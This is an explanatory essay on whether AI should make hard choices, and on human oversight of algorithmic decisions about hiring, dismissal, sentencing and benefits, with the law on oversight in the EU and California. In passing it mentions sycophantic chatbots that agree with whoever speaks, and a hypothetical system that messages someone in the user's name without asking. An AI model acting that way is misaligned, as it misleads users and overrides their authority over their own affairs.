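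Chang also allows people to *drift*. Ruby might go into law because it is easiest or would please her father, without committing to anything about it. Chang counts this as rational, since law is no worse than design. But then it is hard to see why she should not let a machine choose because that is easiest. In a 2026 interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, Chang says only that drifting "would be a shame". If so, leaving a hard choice to a machine would be a missed opportunity more than a mistake.

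Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes lead a project to build systems that hand such choices back to people. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes it as a one-year project using simplified "toy" models. One part is a recruitment system that would alert the hiring committee when two candidates are on a par. The committee members would then say which values matter most, and the system would also use their answer when ranking later candidates. The team is also working on an app for personal decisions. A user describes a choice, and the app identifies whether it is hard, goes through the values at stake and asks what she might commit to.

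Such an app would have to cope with one-sided accounts, as chatbots do. It would also have to recognise that Maya's choice isn't yet hard in Chang's sense, because she lacks a fact she could get by ringing Lena, so it shouldn't advise her to commit yet. But suppose Lena says she was well and free that day but couldn't face another funeral. Maya now knows what happened and may still be torn. If a sincere apology would make staying friends more attractive without settling the matter, then staying and leaving weren't equally good, and they might be on a par.

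### Vagueness and disagreement between scores

John Broome explained these cases differently in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). Suppose a design job is compared with a series of legal careers that are identical except for salary, which ranges from very low to very high. The design job is better than the lowest-paid legal careers and worse than the highest-paid ones, but in the middle range neither option seems better. Chang thinks that in this range it is false that law is better and false that design is better. Broome thinks it is neither true nor false that law is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

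His argument starts from the edges of the zone, which look blurred because no exact salary seems to be the one at which law becomes better. Near the upper edge, then, there should be a salary at which it is false that design is better but indeterminate whether law is. Broome thinks that if "design is better" is false and "law is better" isn't false, law must be better. But then it isn't indeterminate whether law is better. So a zone in which both claims are false can't have blurred edges, and since the edges do seem blurred, Broome concludes that it is vague throughout the zone whether law is better.

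The step from "not false" to "true" is open to doubt, and critics reject it. Chang's own reply is that vagueness would let people settle the matter however they liked, so an account based on vagueness leaves out what makes a choice like Ruby's hard. But this reply relies on her view about coins, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that view.

Engineers don't have to wait for philosophers to settle this. A program can leave a gap in its rankings by using several scoring functions and calling one option better only when they all agree. Suppose each career gets marks out of ten for pay and for creativity. Law gets 8 and 4, law with a raise 8.5 and 4, and design 5 and 7. One function gives pay a weight of 0.6 and creativity 0.4, and the other swaps the weights:

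| | Pay counts more | Creativity counts more |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Law with a raise | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Design | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Both functions rank law with a raise above law without one, but only one function ranks the two law options above design. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and ordinary numbers are enough to produce it. A large enough raise would put law above design on both functions. With a pay mark of 10, for example, law would score 7.6 and 6.4.

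The table leaves open what the disagreement means. The functions could be two ways of making "better" precise, as Broome might say, two guesses about Ruby's real priorities, or two sets of priorities she could reasonably have. Wang suggests a design based on the last interpretation, drawing on work by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, but doesn't test it. A machine could therefore flag Ruby's choice without anyone accepting parity as a fourth relation.

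Somebody still has to decide how far apart the weights should be. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the two functions would rank law and design differently at the original salary, but the small raise would put law ahead on both. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the program would flag as hard many choices that Ruby finds easy.

### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws a much stronger conclusion from Chang's theory:

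1. Every machine-learning system needs an objective function, which reduces how well it is doing to a single number.
2. Single numbers can't represent options that are on a par.
3. Therefore machine learning can't resolve hard choices.

These premises concern different numbers, because the penalty used to train a language model scores its predictions of text, not Ruby's careers. If people in her position tend to write that neither career is better, a model lowers its penalty by predicting that they will. Goodman published the paper before ChatGPT existed. Wang points out that an advanced chatbot may well describe such a choice as hard and explain what each option has in its favour. But Wang thinks the chatbot is only playing the part of a decision-maker, because it has no goals of its own at stake. That matters if the chatbot is meant to make the choice, but much less if Ruby only wants help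 thinking about it.

Goodman is more persuasive on whether machines can learn what people value by watching what they choose, as some researchers hope. If Ruby picks design, an observer might infer that she thought it at least as good as law. But she may have thought the two were on a par and then committed to design, in which case part of her reason didn't exist until she chose. Or she may have picked arbitrarily. The record of her choice is the same in each case, so a system could predict millions of career choices accurately and still misunderstand what people valued.

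Goodman's main example is fairness, which he treats as an essentially contested concept in Gallie's sense. Suppose a company wants hiring software that is fair to men and women. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have shown that three plausible conditions for fair scores generally can't all hold at once. Goodman concludes that the definitions of fairness are on a par, that only people can commit to one, and that leaving that choice to a machine would be "unconscionable".

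The mathematical result shows that the company can't satisfy every condition, but it doesn't show that the options are on a par. Options can exclude each other without being on a par. A woman whose dental appointment clashes with her sister's wedding can't attend both, but the choice is easy. It is also unclear who would commit, because Chang describes commitment as something one person does alone, whereas a company has managers, staff and applicants who want different things. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends her idea to such groups and treats the outcome as a matter for debate between parties with different amounts of power.

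### Recognising a hard choice and resolving it

Wang separates two abilities that Goodman treats as one. *Identifying* a hard choice means distinguishing it from a tie and from a case where one option is better. *Resolving* it means forming a preference by deliberating, without learning new facts or choosing arbitrarily.

Standard methods fail at the first task. One common method combines all the goals into a single score, so it can't represent a gap. Another lists every option that can't be improved in one respect without making it worse in another. But Wang notes that such a list could include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the second option is better in one respect, getting cake. Requiring several scoring functions to agree might solve this problem.

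Wang thinks resolving hard choices is more difficult for machines. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his mother. If the student deliberates and decides to fight, he changes his priorities and so partly remakes himself. Wang holds that no known AI system can revise its own aims in that way, though he relies on expert opinion and doesn't try to prove it. He also doubts that people should want such a system, since its new aims might conflict with theirs.

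Chang's solution is for the machine to ask a person, but Wang argues that this won't work in many settings. A self-driving car constantly trades speed and comfort against small risks to other people. If it handed every hard trade-off to the driver, it would be useless and probably dangerous. So developers have to either let it pick arbitrarily or give it more freedom over its aims than seems safe. This is a serious objection to a general rule that machines should stop and ask, but it has little force in Maya's case, because she has weeks to decide and the delay won't cause an accident.

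People may also prefer not to decide. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that it is sometimes good when a machine's decision leaves no human responsible. A woman who has to choose between her dying father's comfort and a few more weeks of his life might be relieved to let something else decide, and it would be hard to tell her she was wasting a chance to define herself.

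### When one option is better

Kozlovski argues that we are authors when we make hard choices and detectives looking for the best answer when we make ordinary ones, so leaving hard choices to AI would mean giving up the power to shape who we are. But he also writes that if there were a correct answer about his ideal job, it would be absurd to ignore it just because the decision was personal. That suggests machines could take over whenever one option is better. Suppose that Maya clearly ought to ring Lena and that the chatbot reliably gets such questions right.

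Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) gives a reason for Maya to work it out herself. In Hills's example, Eleanor realises that eating meat raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. For Hills, such understanding is a set of abilities, including explaining the reasons in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in similar cases.

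Hills thinks this matters because acting well includes acting for the right reasons. If Maya rings only because the chatbot told her to, she does the right thing, but not out of concern for Lena, and Lena might be hurt to find out. Maya would also be poorly prepared if the call didn't go as expected, because she wouldn't know the reasons for the chatbot's advice.

Yet people rely on wise friends all the time. Aristotle quotes the poet Hesiod, who thought it best to work everything out for oneself but also praised those who listen to good advice. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that if your friend judges a moral question more reliably than you do, and a mistake would wrong somebody else, you should follow your friend, because avoiding that wrong matters more than reaching the answer yourself. This argument applies to Maya because her mistake could hurt Lena.

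Hills can accept much of this, because she distinguishes deferring to a verdict from taking advice. When Tom advises Maya, he points out things she has overlooked, and she weighs them for herself. But a chatbot can also point out such things, for example by explaining why someone might avoid a funeral out of shame. Hills's argument therefore favours advisers who give reasons, human or not, over those who only give answers. And if Maya still can't see the reasons when she has to act, Enoch seems right that she should defer to the better judge.

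Another reason to decide for oneself is that the life is one's own. Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person is partly the author of her life. Someone whose life goes well only because others run it lacks this autonomy, even if she would have made worse choices herself. In the interview with Cherwell, Chang says similarly that a person who listens to her well-meaning parents about everything becomes the version of herself that they want.

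An author can take advice, though, and even follow it without argument. If Maya has seen Tom judge people well for twenty years, trusting him this time is her decision, and she can stop whenever she likes. She could trust a chatbot on the same terms if it had a good enough record. So authorship is a strong reason against a system that messages Lena in Maya's name without asking her. It is also a reason for Maya not to hand over so many decisions that she no longer has opinions of her own, but it is hardly a reason to ignore good advice.

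Maya can't delegate some of what she has to do. The chatbot may be right that Lena deserves forgiveness, but Maya hasn't forgiven Lena while she still holds the funeral against her. And if friends must care about each other for their own sake, Maya can't keep the friendship going just by following instructions to stay in touch.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that people who leave such judgements to machines may lose the skill of making them, or never develop it. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she compares moral skills to the crafts that workers lost when machines took over their jobs. It takes practice to notice that a friend is ashamed rather than cold, or to know when to apologise.

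People can lose some skills, such as long division, without much harm, but Maya would need moral skill even with a perfect adviser. The adviser has only the information she gives it, so she has to notice what is worth telling it. When Lena starts crying on the phone, Maya won't have time to ask it what to say. And if the adviser became less reliable after an update, she would need some judgement of her own to notice.

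Someone who took every problem to Tom might lose the same skills. But Tom goes to bed, gets tired of the subject and sometimes asks Maya what she thinks, while a chatbot is available at any hour. Vallor presents the loss as a risk, but thinks technology could also improve moral skills. To find out which happens, researchers would have to randomly choose who uses a chatbot for advice over a long period, then ask everyone to judge new quarrels without help. The results would probably depend on how people used the chatbot. If Maya wrote down how Lena might see the funeral before reading the chatbot's view, she would get practice as well as advice.

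## Human oversight of decisions about other people

Maya can claim the decision about Lena as hers partly because it affects her own life. A judge sentencing a stranger can't make that claim, because the decision mainly affects someone else. The same is true of an official who stops somebody's benefits, a manager who hires or dismisses people, and a doctor treating a patient who can't speak. If a person should make these decisions, it must be for other reasons.

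Suppose Tom, a warehouse worker, missed nine shifts this spring while his father was ill. His employer's software scores workers for reliability and recommends dismissing him. The employer wants his manager, Dana, involved in the decision.

### Forms of oversight

Dana could decide herself whether to dismiss Tom, weighing the score alongside everything else she knows about him. She could approve a decision the software has already made, by signing a letter it has drafted. She could have only the power to stop a dismissal, if letters go out every Friday unless she intervenes. Or she could hear appeals, and look at Tom's dismissal only after he complains.

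"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must make, approve or be able to stop a decision that a machine prepares, so it covers very different jobs. If Dana has 200 letters to approve in four hours, she has 72 seconds for each. If she can only stop letters, she has to notice errors without being alerted to them. If Tom appeals, he tells her what is wrong, which may be something the software never recorded. But he has to know that he can appeal, and he may have no wages while he waits.

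### Four premises

People who want a human decision in such cases usually rely on one of these premises:

1. A person will catch mistakes that the machine makes.
2. When a decision harms someone, somebody must be answerable for it.
3. Anyone who stands to lose a job, a home or their freedom should get a hearing from someone who can understand their reasons.
4. The people who live under public values should be the ones to settle them.

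Greater machine accuracy alone would refute only the premise about mistakes. A system that made one error in a million would still leave somebody wrongly dismissed and entitled to an answer and a hearing. Its accuracy also wouldn't settle what counts as a good enough reason to dismiss people.

### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

A reviewer improves accuracy only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Let a be the share of cases the machine gets right, h the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct verdicts that she wrongly overturns. Her review changes accuracy by

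(1 − a)h − af.

Suppose Dana corrects 80% of the software's mistakes and wrongly overturns 10% of its correct verdicts. In 1,000 cases, this is what she achieves:

| Software's accuracy alone | Mistakes she corrects | Correct verdicts she overturns | Accuracy after her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 80 | 88.0% |
| 90% | 80 | 90 | 89.0% |
| 99% | 8 | 99 | 89.9% |

Dana's skill is the same in every row, but once the software is right more than about 89% of the time, her review makes the decisions less accurate. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a wrongful dismissal is much worse than keeping a poor worker, the employer could let Dana cancel dismissals but not add any, and accept some loss of accuracy.

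Experiments with real people have found something similar. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the average score is 2.3 points lower.

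People working with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. But an organisation that can choose between a person, a machine and both will want to know whether the combination beats the better of the two working alone. On average, it didn't:

| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 |
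| Tasks where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Tasks where the person was better alone | +0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between that gain and the loss on decision tasks is statistically reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work lets a person supply the idea while the AI fills in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice. Dana's review of Tom's dismissal has the same structure.

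In one of the experiments, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The people with advice did worse than the AI alone, but they could still have been picking out its mistakes better than chance. Suppose they overrode the AI on 20 of every 100 reviews. To lose four points, they must have been right on eight of them and wrong on 12. The AI would then have been wrong on 40% of the reviews they overrode, compared with 27% overall. When participants classified pictures of birds, which they did better than the AI, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI's advice 90%.

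The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because researchers learn which of the two is better only after testing both, and an employer buying new software may not know. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, combinations fell short of whichever did better alone by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage,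 so the agents may have made errors that nobody found. But the new studies hardly overlap with the old ones and show the same pattern.

If accuracy were all that mattered, an employer whose software was more accurate than its managers should often let the software decide alone. If there is another reason for a person to make the decision, the same research supports giving that person the software's advice.

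People also have biases. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites evidence that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Two judges can also treat the same defendant differently, while a fixed program gives the same score each time. This is the strongest reply to the premise about mistakes, because it applies even to only moderately good machines.

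However, a system can accurately predict the wrong thing. COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. This differs from whether the defendant will commit a crime, and even more from what sentence the defendant deserves. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home because of abuse or neglect. Even a perfect prediction of removal wouldn't prove neglect, because the authorities might be wrong to remove the child. "Neglect" is a thick concept, like "betrayal", and somebody has to judge whether it fits a particular family.

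### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It can cause two kinds of error. Dana might miss a serious problem because the software raised no alarm, or she might sign Tom's dismissal even though his file contains an approved request for leave.

Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. A token human signature is enough to get around a ban on solely automated decisions, and people with real discretion often use it badly. The policies that call for meaningful involvement do not define it.

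Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Other studies found that automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine. An algorithm can also change how people weigh evidence without their noticing. In simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations. Dana might likewise start to think of Tom mainly as someone who misses shifts, although she has watched him train half the new staff.

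Courts have sometimes relied on judges' discretion as a safeguard anyway. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the score isn't allowed to change the sentence, there is no reason to consult it, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's worries about the score's errors.

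The case against human review is weaker than Green sometimes suggests. He mentions an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their tool's errors. He also describes experiments in which people did better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's suggestion. Dana could do this by reading Tom's file and making a preliminary decision before opening the software's score.

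AI explanations may also be more useful than they used to be. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and the 2024 meta-analysis found no reliable effect. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its output. This newer result is a correlation, and it concerns generative AI, whereas Green's evidence predates ChatGPT. It also doesn't isolate automation bias, because people working with AI can underperform when they trust it too little as well as too much.

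Frequent disagreement with the software is a poor test of whether a reviewer is really reviewing, although some official guidance treats it as a sign of this. If the software is nearly always right, careful and careless reviewers will both rarely disagree with it. A better check would be to slip files with known mistakes, and files known to be correct, into Dana's pile. The employer could then measure h and f instead of guessing them. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays.

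### Answerability and blame without control

If Tom loses his job because of an error, he can reasonably demand that somebody explain it, correct it and accept the consequences. Software can't do this, because it can't lose a job or owe him an apology. The premise about answerability would therefore hold even if the software became much more accurate.

The best reply is that people can be held responsible for a decision they did not make. A carmaker is held responsible for its brakes, although no employee decides each time whether a car will stop. Similarly, the director who bought the software could be held responsible for every dismissal it recommends. In many cases it would also be better to blame the director than Dana, because the director can have the software changed or withdrawn.

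In practice, blame often falls on the person nearest the decision. Suppose the employer buys the software because its judgements are better than managers', then gives Dana 72 seconds to check each dismissal letter. She can't see how the software reached its score. If she overrides it and the worker then performs badly, she has to explain why she ignored the company's system, and if she approves a letter that turns out to be wrong, her signature is on it. She counts as the human who made the decision, even though she didn't choose the software, set the threshold for dismissal or decide how much time she would have.

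The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green describes a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation, and the chief said that facial recognition hadn't failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the department had chosen to use the system, and the chief had admitted that it gave the wrong answer 96% of the time.

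The officers bore some of the blame, since they could have investigated properly. But having a human in the loop made it easier for the people who chose the system to avoid responsibility. An organisation can also use the human to defend a system from criticism before anything goes wrong. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but called it just a "second opinion" when people objected.

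Answerability is therefore a reason to name somebody who controls the system and will be held responsible for its failures. It is a weaker reason to have a manager sign every letter, but it does support one kind of individual attention. Only someone who has looked at Tom's case can explain why he in particular should lose his job, because the software's 98% accuracy rate is not a reason specific to him.

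### The claim to a hearing

If Dana talks to Tom before deciding, he can tell her about his father. She may learn a missing fact, though a more accurate system with better records might make the conversation unnecessary for that purpose. But Tom may also want the person with power over him to understand why he put his father first, and to take his reason seriously even if she still dismisses him. The German lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Europe's restriction on automated decisions to a similar idea, that nobody should become "the mere object of a machine decision".

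Nobody has settled whether machines can understand people's reasons, and the answer partly determines whether only a human can give such a hearing. If machines could understand them, Tom might get a better hearing from a machine that had read everything he submitted than from a manager in a hurry. A system that just agreed with whoever was speaking, as sycophantic chatbots tend to, could not replace either. Tom might still want a hearing from someone who can also lose a parent, but it's unclear how much weight an employer or a court should give that wish.

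Another reply is that appeals might be enough. The software could decide first, and a person could hear everyone who objects. This would cost much less than a hearing for everyone and would let human reviewers concentrate on disputed cases. Appeals seem adequate for a parking fine, because the authority can refund the money.

Appeals work less well when the harm is serious or hard to undo. Nobody can give back a month in jail, and Tom might lose his flat before he wins his appeal. Green adds that many people don't know they can appeal or can't afford to. Suppose software wrongly stops the benefits of 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and 80 of the appeals succeed. The appeals panel would have corrected most of the cases it saw, but 920 people would still be without money they were entitled to. The panel may also suffer from automation bias. So appeals can replace an earlier hearing when delay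 does little harm and objecting is easy, but a person should hear Tom before he loses his job.

People also defend human decisions by arguing that judges can explain the sentence they impose, whereas a machine's explanation may not match how it reached its output. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, doubts that this favours human judges as much as people think. Judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do even when they know all the facts, and Cox argues that a judge who responds rationally to this uncertainty generally won't give the kind of explanation people demand of machines.

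A judge might think it 60% likely that a longer sentence would be slightly more just, and 40% likely that it would be gravely unjust. She could sensibly choose the shorter sentence to avoid the risk of a grave injustice. But if she argues in her written opinion only that the shorter sentence is just, her explanation will seem complete while leaving out her actual reasoning. It still has some value, because the defendant can ask her questions and challenge her reasons.

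### Who settles public values

Some people reply to all these arguments that the person affected has a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox discusses versions of this view from the legal scholars Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese, and objects that it assumes we know what "better" means. A system might predict exactly how likely each defendant is to be arrested again, but somebody still has to decide whether a 30% risk justifies keeping someone in jail, which means weighing that person's freedom against other people's safety.

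Cox also rejects choosing one answer and building the system around it. The judge in the example had reason to consider the 40% chance that a long sentence was gravely unjust. A machine whose designers had picked the more likely view would ignore that chance, however accurate its predictions. This problem may not be permanent, since designers could try to represent several views and how much is at stake under each. But they would still have to decide which views to include and how much weight to give each.

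The premise that people should settle the values they live under therefore doesn't depend on machines being inaccurate. But it doesn't clearly support having a human decide each case. A legislature could set the level of risk and let a machine apply it, which might be more democratic than letting an unelected judge set it. If Dana forgives nine absences and the manager of another warehouse forgives only three, neither is expressing the public's will.

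Green proposes moving oversight from individual cases to the institution. Before a government agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify its choice in writing and give evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public would then review the plan, and the agency couldn't proceed with it without approval. This gives the decision to people who can refuse the system altogether, which a reviewer in Dana's position can't do.

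Public approval can't settle everything in advance, though. A legislature can specify a number of absences more easily than it can specify what counts as neglecting a child, for the same reason that no set of rules determines what loyalty requires. New cases will keep raising questions of value that nobody foresaw, and a court or an official must then answer for how they apply the word. The best arrangement is probably for the public to control the system as a whole and for people to judge the cases that its rules don't clearly settle. Someone would also need to review a sample of the supposedly easy cases, because a machine may misclassify hard cases as easy.

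### What the law requires the human to do

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the automated decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Where the exception is consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

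Article 22 doesn't specify what the human has to read, how long to spend on it or whom to talk to, but European regulators have said that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. An employer in the EU that dismissed people almost automatically because of bad reliability scores might therefore be covered, even if a manager signed the dismissal letters.

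The European Commission has proposed turning Article 22 from a right into a list of cases where automated decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The campaign group EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise text among the member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament can't start until its members agree theirs, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article applies in the meantime.

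Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, and its duties fall mainly on the companies that build them. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules set conditions for good oversight, but they don't require the overseer to open the file of the person the decision is about.

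The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features. Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate, so it might not prevent an arrest like the one in Detroit.

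None of these high-risk duties applies yet. EU lawmakers have postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and access to benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices.

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law limiting employers' use of AI to discipline or dismiss employees. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely *solely* on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on it *primarily*, they must have a human "corroborate" the decision. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law more broadly, as a ban on relying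 on AI to decide to fire someone. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, with a penalty of $500 per violation.

The Californian law doesn't cover hiring, although a bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 did, as The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes. A separate Californian law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

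The dismissal law's weakness is what it counts as corroboration. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier draft required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". The final version lets the reviewer use either the system's input data or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews.

In Tom's case, this difference could decide the outcome. If Dana checks the software's decision against the same timecards, she will find that he missed nine shifts and may consider the decision corroborated. If she opens his personnel file, she will see that he was on approved leave. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* uses a similar example to show how the law should protect workers, but it assumes that the reviewer looks at the file.

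The law doesn't require Dana to speak to Tom before dismissing him. Afterwards, the employer must notify him that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result. The notice must also give him a person to contact for more information, but the law doesn't require that person to reconsider the decision. If he asks, the employer must describe the data about him. If his leave was legally protected, he may have a claim under other employment laws, but he would have to bring it after losing his job.
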